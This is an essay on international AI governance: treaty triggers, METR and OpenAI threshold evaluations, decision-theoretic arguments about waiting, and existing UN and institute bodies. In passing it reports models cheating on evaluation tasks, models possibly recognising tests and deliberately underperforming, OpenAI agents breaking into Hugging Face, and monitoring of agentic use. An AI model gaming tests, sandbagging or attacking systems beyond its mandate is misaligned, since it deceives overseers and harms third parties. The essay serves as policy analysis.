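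Drafters could reduce the problem by agreeing on a scoring rule beforehand, but each rule has drawbacks. Counting cheating as failure gives a model a low score just when it is finding clever ways around its instructions. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR without data for several of the longest tasks. A treaty could start a review if the system's score crossed the threshold under any reasonable scoring method. Engineers would then judge the system's work on several real multiweek projects. The treaty would also have to specify how often the system must succeed, which Sarma and colleagues do not.

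METR still concluded, based on other test results from OpenAI and the long-term trend, that the model was not far beyond its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. This was probably a better guide than any of the three estimates, but it was a judgement, so it matters who makes it and whether they can publish it. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information. METR warns the public not to treat the arrangement as robust oversight. A treaty's testers would need the right to report to the declaring body without the company's consent.

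No outside body measures the trigger based on automated research. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Its own models made the ratings. At that pace the share could pass half within a year. But "leads" may not mean the same as "substantially automated", and another company could define either term to suit itself. Sarma and colleagues expect companies to be reluctant to develop or share such figures on their own, and suggest that companies agree on standard formats now.

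Karnofsky's tripwire for automated research is stricter. To trip it, AI would have to do everything that a leading company's main research teams do, at similar cost, or make AI progress dramatically faster than it was from 2022 to 2024. Outsiders could partly check the pace of progress from released models, but they would learn about it late, since a company can use a model internally for months before releasing it.

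### What followed when OpenAI crossed its own threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, is the clearest real example. A model reaches the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

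On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for a forthcoming model called Astra. It had concluded this the night before, after several days of tests. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Karnofsky's buffer worked as intended here, because the precautions started before anyone had confirmed the capability.

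OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models. It also stopped one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned run on hold. It took these precautions partly because of the threshold, but also because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July.

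OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, it declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model two days after that (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026) and limited the most advanced cyber functions to selected testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company warned the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work.

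The trigger therefore led to stronger safeguards, some delay and restricted access. OpenAI's original 2023 rules might have required more. Karnofsky quotes a provision that barred further development of any model still rated Critical with safeguards in place. By 2026 a Critical rating required strong safeguards during development and before release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 revision, argues that the newer text commits the company to little because it doesn't state how much assurance the safeguards must provide. OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the decisive tests, declared the result and judged its own response. Its judgement may have been right, but a rival government would have had no way to check.

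The next pause followed an accident. In September one of OpenAI's models got limited internet access during training, and the company stopped training its most capable models until 1 October, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model now needs a safety review before each new stage of development, and that the company has held back a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Accidents are useful additional triggers because they are easier to recognise than capabilities, but an accident may already have caused some harm.

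### When rivals are not bound

A company that stops at a threshold while its competitors continue may lose its lead without making anyone safer. Karnofsky therefore accepts that early voluntary commitments may need an escape clause that releases a company if someone outside the rules is close to building a more capable model.

Anthropic's earlier policy promised to pause development if necessary until safeguards were ready. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company dropped this pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is understandable for one company, but if the three leading developers are within a few months of one another and all have such a clause, none of them has to pause. A treaty could solve this problem only if it covered all the leading developers.

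On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders made a related proposal for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each limit. At the first, they would have to show that they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI's leaders cited the competitive disadvantage caused by the September pause as a reason for common standards.

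The proposed indicator is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, combined with other tests. Perplexity takes few resources to measure and is hard to saturate, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes serious weaknesses. Values are difficult to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal includes an indicator and a response, but leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. A treaty would still need independent testers and someone with authority to act on their results.

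Karnofsky thought voluntary promises would show regulators what works, but that the framework would eventually need regulation and probably international coordination.

### Missed detections and false alarms

A trigger can fail by missing a dangerous capability or by reporting one that isn't there. According to Karnofsky, a model may seem weak because testers haven't found the right instructions or tools, or strong because it has memorised similar tasks.

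The earlier example with three arrival dates can show how accurate a trigger must be. Suppose governments adopt light rules but prepare the strict regime and agree to switch to it if a trigger occurs. Testers have a 70% chance of detecting a 2028 arrival in time, and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm if AI is going to arrive later. The expected loss if AI arrives in 2028 is then 39 (0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 60).

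| Design | Arrival in 2028 | Arrival in 2035 | Arrival in 2050 | Largest regret | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict regime now | 30 | 30 | 40 | 35 | 35 |
| Light rules | 60 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 23 |
| Light rules with trigger | 39 | 21 | 13 | 9 | 20.6 |

The last column uses probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50% for the three dates. Waiting is not in the table, but it would still be the best design if AI arrives in 2050, with a loss of 5. The strict regime's largest regret is therefore 35 (40 − 5). The trigger's regrets compare its average loss with the best design's loss for each date, so they hide some bad outcomes, such as the loss of 60 that still occurs if testers miss an early arrival.

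Let *d* be the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. A detection reduces the loss by 30 if AI arrives in 2028, while a false alarm increases it by 10 if AI arrives in 2035 and by 30 if AI arrives in 2050. The expected gain from adding the trigger is 0.2 × 30*d* − (0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 30)*f*, or 6*d* − 18*f*. The trigger is worth having if the detection rate is more than three times the false-alarm rate. This leaves out the cost of keeping the strict regime ready, which would outweigh the gain at the rates above if it exceeded 2.4.

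The required accuracy depends on the timeline. With Kokotajlo's probabilities, the detection rate has to be only about 1.4 times the false-alarm rate. With Ord's, it has to be 6.3 times as high, which a trigger with a 70% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate barely achieves.

This matters when governments choose the threshold. If a lower threshold raised detection to 90% but doubled false alarms to 20%, the expected gain would fall from 2.4 to 1.8 on the original probabilities but rise from about 4.7 to 5.2 on Kokotajlo's. Governments with different timelines could therefore agree to have a trigger but disagree about how sensitive to make it, and their dispute about dates would resume in a technical committee.

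A good end condition would make that dispute less important. The example assumes that a false alarm makes the strict regime permanent. If members could recognise the mistake and lift the regime after incurring a quarter of the cost, even a detection rate slightly below the false-alarm rate would be enough. Frequent false alarms would still erode credibility and create pressure to relax the standards, as Mengesha notes.

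### Late detection and vetoes

Detection helps only if the strict regime takes effect before the damage occurs. If half of the detections come too late, the useful detection rate falls from 70% to 35%. The loss in 2028 then rises to 49.5, the largest regret rises to 19.5, and the expected gain shrinks to 0.3. If the useful detection rate is below 30%, governments would do better on average without the trigger.

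The threshold also has to allow for the time the regime takes to activate. If activation takes six months and the measured capability doubles every four, the threshold has to be about a third of the dangerous level. Infrequent testing adds to the delay. OpenAI needed only days to evaluate Astra because the model was its own, but an inspectorate that tested each company once a quarter could take three months to notice that a model had crossed the threshold. Testing at fixed points during training would be safer than testing on a calendar schedule.

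A veto can do as much damage as late detection. If vetoes blocked correct and false declarations equally often, they would reduce the trigger's benefit but not make it worse than light rules alone. In practice, though, the government most likely to block a declaration is the one whose company has just built the most powerful system. If vetoes blocked 60% of correct declarations but no false ones, the useful detection rate would be 28%, and the trigger would be slightly worse than light rules alone.

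The treaty could instead let the testers' finding take effect after two weeks unless a large majority rejects it. The accused country could still keep the testers out, so the treaty should treat a refusal of access as if the model had crossed the threshold. The United States and China might not sign on those terms, because states that are unsure of the future usually want more power to block decisions. As a compromise, the treaty could let them veto the full strict regime but not a short freeze, during which the testers could finish their work and the other members could decide how to respond.

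## Postponing the rules until more is known

Governments could agree on very little now and write the rules once they know what AI can do and who controls it. With a trigger, by contrast, they decide in advance what they will do when AI crosses a threshold. Waiting avoids a treaty designed for the wrong future, but by the time governments know enough to write a treaty, they may be unable to agree on it or carry it out.

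### What an open choice is worth

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this kind of choice in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Suppose a company wants to flood a valley to build a dam. The valley can't be restored afterwards, but if the company waits, it can still build the dam next year. Arrow and Fisher showed that when new information is coming, waiting can be right even if the dam looks profitable on average. This is true even for a company that is indifferent to risk, because waiting lets it use what it learns.

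This AI example uses invented numbers. Governments can sign a permanent treaty today or wait five years, by which time they will know whether advanced AI is dangerous. They think both possibilities are equally likely. If AI is dangerous, the treaty prevents harm worth 100, and if it isn't, the treaty prevents progress worth 60. Signing today is therefore worth 20 on average (0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60). Never signing is worth nothing, so governments that compared only these two choices would sign.

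If they wait, they can sign if AI turns out to be dangerous and decline if it doesn't. Suppose the delay allows harm worth 20 in the dangerous case, which reduces the benefit of signing to 80. Waiting is then worth 40 (0.5 × 80). This is 20 more than signing today, and the difference is the option value.

The result depends on the treaty being permanent. If governments could cancel it after five years, limiting its cost to 10, signing today would be worth 45 and would be better than waiting.

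The value of waiting also depends on three conditions. The information has to arrive before most of the harm does. The option to sign later has to survive, which for AI means that rivals are still willing to sign and inspectors can still find the chips. And governments need the capacity to act, including trained staff, legal powers and reliable tests. If these conditions hold independently with probabilities *i*, *s* and *k*, waiting is worth 40 × *i* × *s* × *k*, which is better than signing today only if *i* × *s* × *k* is above 50%. If each probability is 80%, the product is 51%, so waiting is only slightly better. If each is 70%, waiting is worth about 14, which is less than signing today.

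If each of the three conditions has a 60% chance of being met, waiting is worth less than 9. If preparation raised all three chances to 90%, waiting would be worth about 29. Governments would then do better to prepare and wait than to sign today, provided the preparation itself reduced that value by less than about 9.

In AI, both regulating and waiting can be irreversible, so Arrow and Fisher's argument doesn't automatically favour delay. Once a company has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and chips that have spread to hidden facilities may be impossible to track. MIRI's researchers use this kind of reasoning to argue for a halt now. Whether someone prefers to wait or to restrict AI early will depend on whether they think bad rules or dangerous models are harder to undo.

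### Which problems can wait

Another reason to postpone decisions is that advanced AI might help governments solve some of the problems it creates. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought imagine AI compressing a century of technological progress into a few years and forcing governments to make a rapid series of decisions that are hard to reverse. If people by then have superintelligent AI they can trust, they could postpone many of these decisions until it can advise them.

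MacAskill and Moorhouse give two reasons why waiting for AI advice won't always work. First, some problems will arrive before the advice does. For example, AI that can help people create new weapons may appear well before AI that can advise a government on how to control them. Second, some opportunities close early. A group that has already used AI to seize power won't agree to share it, however good the advice. Rules for dividing the resources of space may also be easier to agree on while nobody knows who will reach them first, because states accept fairer terms behind a veil of uncertainty.

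An international institution may do better to postpone detailed rules about technology that doesn't exist yet, such as how to license a superintelligent system. Governments have less reason to postpone agreement on how to share power and benefits, because agreement will probably be harder once one of them is clearly ahead. But such agreements are also the most ambitious, and the ones governments are least willing to discuss today.

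### Radical optionality

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the legal research institute LawAI offer the most developed proposal for preparing to regulate AI without yet restricting it. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), they advise governments to avoid overregulation for now while quickly building the ability to regulate competently later.

The proposal rests on four assumptions. The first is that there is a real possibility transformative AI will arrive within ten years. The second is that nobody knows what it will be able to do, what risks and benefits it will bring, or how best to manage them. The third is that a technology this powerful, with military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight. The fourth is that the capacity to provide that oversight takes years to build. People who expect transformative AI at quite different times can accept the first assumption, and the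 fourth explains why governments can't simply wait.

Most of the measures would give governments information and expert staff. AI companies would publish their safety policies and send more sensitive details, such as test results, to a government office. Independent auditors would later check whether companies follow their own policies. The law would protect employees who report serious dangers, even if their employer has broken no law. Governments would also test models themselves, set security standards to stop foreign spies from stealing them, and hire more experts than they currently need. The essay mentions a possible reserve corps of industry specialists whom the American government could call on in an emergency.

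Winter and Bullock also want rules that officials can update quickly. A California bill passed in 2024, which the governor vetoed, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a system whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. If the bill had become law, the legislature would have had to pass a new law to correct the threshold, whereas a regulator could have changed it much faster.

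One argument against leaving AI to the market is that probably no one would apply the idea consistently. Few people who oppose regulation of nuclear power would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons, and transformative AI might have comparable military uses. On this view, governments will therefore intervene at some point, and an unprepared government is more likely to do it harshly and badly, so people who want less regulation should also want competent regulators.

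Winter and Bullock also reject strict precaution, because a rule that forbids any technology until its makers prove it safe does not account for the harm the rule itself might do. They accept that a small chance of extinction could in theory outweigh large ordinary benefits, but note that AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, and that research would continue in authoritarian states. Attempts to regulate technology in advance also often fail. The United States passed a law on digital home recording in 1992, and personal computers soon made most of it obsolete.

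Lacking a scientific way to compare the risks and benefits, supporters of postponing the rules rely on the observation that new technologies have usually been good for society in the long run. That record is weak evidence about the risk of extinction, because nobody would be here to discuss it if a past technology had killed everyone.

### Whether the burdens are negligible

Winter and Bullock say that their measures would impose only "negligible burdens" on AI companies and that the real costs would fall on taxpayers. This matters because the case for building capacity whatever the timeline depends on it costing little if AI arrives late. In their announcement of the essay, they are more careful, saying only that such policies would not impose significant costs on innovation.

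The stronger version is plausible for reporting. A rule proposed during the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each send the government one email every few months. Companies asked for changes to the details but didn't object to the basic idea. Sending the email takes little work, but a company also has to run the tests whose results it reports, though the leading companies already do much of this.

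The claim is less convincing for the other measures. The essay concedes that public disclosure can expose companies' trade secrets, that audits are more burdensome than reports, and that broad whistleblower protection could help employees take valuable information with them. Security may be the most expensive measure. Winter and Bullock would make their security standards voluntary but suggest tying federal contracts to them, so a company that sells to the government would have little choice but to meet them. OpenAI's monitoring requires an extra 20% of computation, so precautions can be expensive, at least for the most dangerous systems, which are the ones regulators would care about.

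A government that uses its political capital on AI has less for other things, and experts who join a ministry are no longer doing safety research elsewhere. Some argue that governments should still be willing to commit almost unlimited money, effort and political capital, since even a 5% chance of helping would justify this many times over, but that sets no clear limit on what the public gives up.

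If the stakes are high enough to justify almost any public spending for a small chance of success, they might equally justify a rule that slows AI companies by 1%, which Winter and Bullock don't want. They can reply that slowing innovation would also do enormous harm, because AI's benefits are as large as its risks. But that judgement is disputed, so the measures are no longer an improvement without drawbacks that everyone should accept whatever their view of AI.

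The burdens seem small for reporting, testing and hiring, and moderate for audits and security, but all are much lighter than a ban. These measures would also protect less than a ban if transformative AI arrives early. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may not be enough if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. Hiring experts in 2027, for example, would do little about a system that a company finishes in 2028.

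### Options between rivals

Winter and Bullock wrote mainly for democratic governments, particularly the United States and the EU. A national government that has kept its options open can use them on its own, but when several governments share an international option, none can use it unless the others agree.

In the earlier example, suppose a treaty works only if a rival also signs, which it would do with probability *a* today and *b* in five years. Signing today is worth 20*a*, and waiting with good preparation is worth about 29*b*. Waiting is better unless the probability that the rival signs falls by more than about 30%. That probability may fall if one side pulls clearly ahead, or rise if a serious accident frightens both sides. So the value of waiting depends on a political forecast as well as a technical one.

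Preparation can also make rivals less willing to agree. Winter and Bullock mention a prediction by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, that the United States will eventually take over AI development in a crash programme. They don't endorse the prediction, but point out that such a programme would go better if the government had already gathered information and experts. Officials in Beijing could draw the same conclusion and see the preparations as part of a race.

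The table extends their measures to two states that don't trust each other.

| Measure | What carries over |
|---|---|
| Companies report to their government | Each state can require this at home. Passing on the full reports would reveal how advanced its companies are. |
| Public transparency | The rival can read what companies publish but has little reason to trust it. |
| Audits | They help only if both states accept the auditors. |
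| Whistleblower protection | It works within each country. Reporting to a rival government would look like spying. |
| Rules that officials can update | The states would need a joint body, and each would probably demand a veto. |
| Security for model weights | It keeps models from criminals and terrorists, which both want, but also hides them from inspectors. |
| Testing and hiring | Each state gains staff who could later check an agreement. |

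Winter and Bullock propose sharing information across borders only among close allies, for example through the joint tests that British and American institutes run before a model's release. Rivals would have to start with less revealing exchanges. They could compare testing methods without sharing results, or warn each other about an accident without explaining how the system works. Leicht argues that states guard their best models more closely as they realise how valuable the models are. This suggests that even these limited exchanges will get harder, so there is some reason to establish the contacts early.

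### Agreements made after the shock

Leicht doubts that preventive agreements can succeed. The United States can regulate its own companies and wants little from other countries on AI, while middle powers, which might want an agreement most, have neither leverage nor superior expertise. Governments also keep changing their minds about AI, so he thinks people working on international governance should mainly prepare for reactive agreements.

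Leicht starts with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. A ruinously expensive naval arms race continued for years after the First World War, and stopped only once the British could no longer afford it and the Americans had little need of more ships. The parallel with AI is encouraging in one respect, because the agreement required an expensive race but not a catastrophe. However, warships were large and slow to build, so rivals could count them. Even so, the treaty lasted only until the end of 1936, after Japan gave notice that it would leave.

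Leicht's favourite model is the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme. He counts it as reactive, even though it was meant to prevent something, because the danger of nuclear weapons was long established by then. The deal addressed one risk from one country, won the support of China and Russia, and Iran mostly complied. Leicht considers it far more effective than many other efforts against proliferation, during which Israel, India and Pakistan acquired the bomb. The comparison is a little unfair to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which none of those three countries ever joined. The Iran deal also relied on inspectors from the IAEA, which governments had created long before the crisis and which had decades of experience. It shows that a reactive agreement can work well when a preventive institution already exists to carry it out.

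He offers the Treaty of Versailles as a warning. Experts had little influence in 1919 because leaders and voters wanted to punish Germany, and he thinks the resulting treaty helped destroy the Weimar Republic. Historians disagree about how much the treaty contributed to that collapse. Even so, after a deadly AI incident, leaders might ban whatever caused it and neglect a greater risk that nobody has yet seen, or use the agreement to punish the country whose company was responsible.

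Leicht expects many small openings for international agreement, such as after an AI-assisted cyberattack, after a dangerous model reaches a rogue state, or when lost jobs cause mass migration. Heads of government would settle most of the terms themselves in emergency meetings, with hastily assembled advisers. He therefore recommends keeping proposals ready "in the drawer". They should be short, use the language of the officials who will apply them, and consist of parts that leaders can adopt separately. Each part should remain useful regardless of how many countries join or how they enforce it. He would rather have many people draft rough texts for many possible crises than a few people perfect a single text. He also wants countries that often mediate, such as Switzerland and Qatar, to understand AI well enough to help.

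Having a treaty text ready in advance solves only part of the problem, because drafting is often not the slowest step, as the founders of the chemical weapons inspectorate found. Leicht himself notes that his scenarios leave little time to build institutions. Advance preparation would therefore also have to include tested inspection methods and a list of people ready to use them, which cost far more than a few pages of treaty text.

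### Crises as openings

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), published in March by the London policy institute Chatham House, takes a similar position. It argues that competition between the United States and China makes binding agreement close to impossible for now, and that rapid progress may become possible only when a crisis makes inaction too damaging. The crisis might be a financial crash caused by AI systems, a deadly mistake by an autonomous weapon, or a loss of control over a model. Governments decide faster during a crisis, and those that would normally block an agreement find it harder to do so.

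Their examples include the 2007–08 financial crisis, which led to stricter international rules for banks and a new body, the Financial Stability Board. The WannaCry attack of 2017, in which malicious software locked computers around the world, led countries to strengthen their national cyber authorities. They use COVID-19 as a warning, and Chatham House describes the response as improvised. They conclude that governments respond best when they can use existing institutions, experts and monitoring. The financial case fits this conclusion well, since the committee that wrote the new banking rules had existed since 1974.

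In their Chatham House paper, Wilkinson and colleagues recommend much of what Leicht does, including ready-made treaty texts in separate modules, but they go further in preparing for a crisis. National AI institutes would have formal powers to act in a crisis, under conditions defined beforehand. Companies and governments would develop technical means to shut down a model or limit the damage quickly. Officials and experts would build informal contacts across borders, as cybersecurity agencies already have, and plan how to explain a crisis to the public without causing panic. The recommendations are based on the observation that crises mostly activate existing mechanisms.

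Leicht expects narrow deals between a few states, whereas Wilkinson and colleagues hope that one large shock could lead to rapid, binding and lasting international change. The examples they cite better support Leicht's narrower expectation. The quick agreement after Chernobyl, for instance, covered only notification, and stricter obligations took much longer.

These cases are also an imperfect guide because, in each of them, enough of the world survived, with its governments intact, to write better rules afterwards. An AI takeover would leave no such opportunity. Even a survivable crisis makes waiting less attractive, because governments then learn from the harm itself. If the two-period example assumed harm of 50 during the delay instead of 20, waiting would be worth at most 25, and the joint probability of the three conditions would have to exceed 80% for waiting to be better than signing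 today.

Leicht's best answer is that governments can't sign an agreement today, so comparing waiting with signing now is irrelevant. If he is right, they should compare waiting with preparation to waiting without it, and preparing is clearly better. But his answer applies only to agreements that are impossible today. It doesn't justify postponing a modest agreement that governments could conclude now, such as a shared definition of a serious incident.

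### Rehearsing the decision

RAND has tested what officials might do on the day they learn that AGI has arrived. Rich Girven reports that its researchers ran two-hour "Day After AGI" exercises 52 times, using nine crises. Policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders spent a total of more than 1,400 hours in them, which implies about 13 players per session.

RAND ran one scenario six times in which China announces a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year. An American company then says it has already built AGI and asks Washington for immediate support. Even experienced policymakers struggled, and the same needs came up repeatedly: a credible way to check technical claims, a procedure for working with the leading AI companies, quick analysis of threats, and the ability to act very quickly.

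All four concern the capacity to act, and the first also concerns whether useful information arrives. The government learns very little from a company's announcement if nobody outside the company can check it. The company in the scenario has an obvious reason to exaggerate, and China would have to decide whether to believe a claim that even the US government couldn't confirm.

The exercises are more useful for identifying missing tools than for predicting behaviour. Players who have two hours and face no real consequences may be bolder or more confused than officials in a crisis. The exercises also don't measure how much better players would do with more preparation. RAND could test that by giving half the groups a ready-made agreement and a verified technical assessment, then comparing their decisions with those of the other half.

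### The response to the incidents of 2026

By the end of September 2026, less than three months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, 20 countries and the European Union had issued a statement on AI. The United States and China had agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, and six companies had signed an accord at the White House, but none of these measures limits what anyone may build.

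The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. It is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it, and in October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. The accord could produce useful audits, but only American companies signed it, so it gives Beijing no assurance beyond what those companies choose to publish.

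The US and China quickly agreed on a channel for AI incident alerts. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent, the US treasury secretary, proposed it to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and left chip export controls out of the proposal. The two governments announced the channel five days later. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the talks as part of wider trade consultations, led by Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng.

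The US-China text on a communication channel for AI incidents is very short. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official versions, which promise the channel and an exchange of views on risks and benefits. Neither version defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said China agreed.

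Most details were still open two months later. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher quoted by VOA, expected the channel to cover incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and thought anything affecting the control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements left out who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert. The governments scheduled their next round of talks for 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News.

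The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen, that humans should take part in military decisions involving AI, is even less settled. No written statement after the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent spoke of "any military decisions" and, in the same sentence, of "major military actions", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The first phrase would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might cover only the decision to start a war. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. China's account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), mentions no specific military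 commitment.

It is hard to say how much of this the Hugging Face attack caused. The channel suits that kind of event, and Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks an agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely reason to use it. The timing also fits, as the agreement followed weeks of calls for stricter rules from prominent people in technology and politics. But the governments mentioned no incident in the sentences announcing the channel. American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI risks in Geneva in 2024, and later that year Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The attack probably led the two governments to agree on the channel sooner and influenced its form, but they might well have agreed on something similar without it.

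The year's events support Leicht's expectation of narrow deals better than the larger hope of Wilkinson and colleagues. Wilkinson and colleagues could fairly reply that the attack was not the kind of crisis they meant, because it did neither government great harm. Trump still opposed international regulation after the attack, and at the Shenzhen summit he called AI "almost completely good". Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that AI mistakes will keep killing people until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider. He wants governments to work out beforehand how such errors could start or escalate a war.

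Two of the three conditions for waiting were met in 2026. Information arrived within weeks, because Hugging Face disclosed the attack and OpenAI published its findings. The option remained open, since both governments were still willing to talk. But they lacked capacity, beginning with the domestic reporting rules that Triolo thinks the channel needs. Washington could have started on these rules years ago. The reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed might not have covered an attack like this one, but officials would by now have had practice in receiving such information from the companies most likely to cause the next incident, and in protecting it.

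## How current and proposed bodies fare under three arrival dates

In 2023 many experts wanted one global body for AI, modelled on the UN's climate panel or its civil aviation agency. According to a Carnegie Endowment article (2024), interest in that idea had faded within a year because AI raises too many different problems and governments are too divided for a single organisation. By December 2026 governments had created a UN panel of scientists, an annual UN conference, a treaty that has not taken effect and a loose network of national testing institutes.

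An international institution could do four things about transformative AI: assess the evidence for all governments, set standards, verify that states and companies keep their promises, and make decisions in an emergency. How well it could do each depends heavily on whether transformative AI arrives in 2028, 2035 or 2050.

### The bodies that exist in December 2026

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (August 2025) created the UN's two AI bodies. The first is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts summarise existing research in an annual report and can add short briefs on urgent subjects. They may not prescribe policies or consider military AI, and the resolution gives them no right to demand data from companies. No more than two members may share a nationality, so the United States and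 China together have only four of the 40 seats. By the panel's figures, those two countries hold 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers.

The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, brings governments, companies and civil society together for up to two days a year. Its co-chairs write a summary, but nobody has to act on it. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 163 countries sent delegations to the first meeting, in Geneva in July.

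The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights is the only one of these arrangements with binding rules. The rules cover public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each government can apply the same rules directly or take other suitable measures. Members must assess risks, give people a way to challenge harmful decisions, and consider whether some uses need a ban. But they don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect national security, and it excludes national defence and most research.

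Nine countries and the EU founded the network of AI safety and security institutes in November 2024. China is not a member. The institutes compare testing methods and have tested models together, but the network has no treaty and no power over companies. In most cases, its members see unreleased models because the developers let them.

| Body | Members | Money | How governments can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
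| UN panel | 40 experts with three-year terms | Existing UN resources and gifts, so far from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund | By General Assembly resolution, with a review due in the 2027–28 session |
| Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members and other interested groups | Existing UN resources and gifts | By General Assembly resolution, at the same review |
| Council of Europe convention | Only the EU had ratified it by September 2026 | Each member pays for its own compliance | Every member must accept an amendment |
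| Institute network | Nine countries and the EU at its founding | Each government funds its own institute | By informal agreement |

### Evidence that arrives too late

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote its first report in about three months. The panel (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to make important decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. Co-chair Maria Ressa repeated the warning to reporters, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

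The panel gives several causes. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results companies choose to share. Public tests soon become too easy. Some models may also recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it. This is worse than a delay, because a government that waited for evidence could receive falsely reassuring results.

Governments also lack evidence about remedies. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to voluntary codes, and found little research on whether they work in practice. A government that acts early therefore has to guess both which dangers to expect and which rules will help.

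The panel suggests more realistic tests, better methods for looking inside models, and monitoring of how systems behave after release. It considers the dilemma serious but not insurmountable. That is plausible if transformative AI arrives in 2035 or 2050, but optimistic if it arrives in 2028, because most of these remedies require access that companies control.

The panel's procedures add some delay. Its members summarise other people's research, and Ressa said they required a broad scientific consensus before including a finding. Consensus about a new danger may form only after the danger is obvious. The next annual report will come out for the second Dialogue in May 2027, according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*.

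Briefs are faster to produce. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first on 21 September, about ten weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and announced it in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel found that the attack combined three conditions that researchers had long warned about: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. It distinguished what had happened from what more capable agents might do, and did not predict a severe loss of control. Ten weeks is quick for 40 scientists from 37 countries, but they depended on what OpenAI and Hugging Face had published.

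### A standards body without inspectors

Robert Trager, who works on international AI governance at Oxford, wrote in Foreign Affairs in December that he sees little hope at present of a binding treaty on the pace of AI development (Trager 2026). He thinks governments could instead create an international standards body within months, much sooner than a treaty organisation could start.

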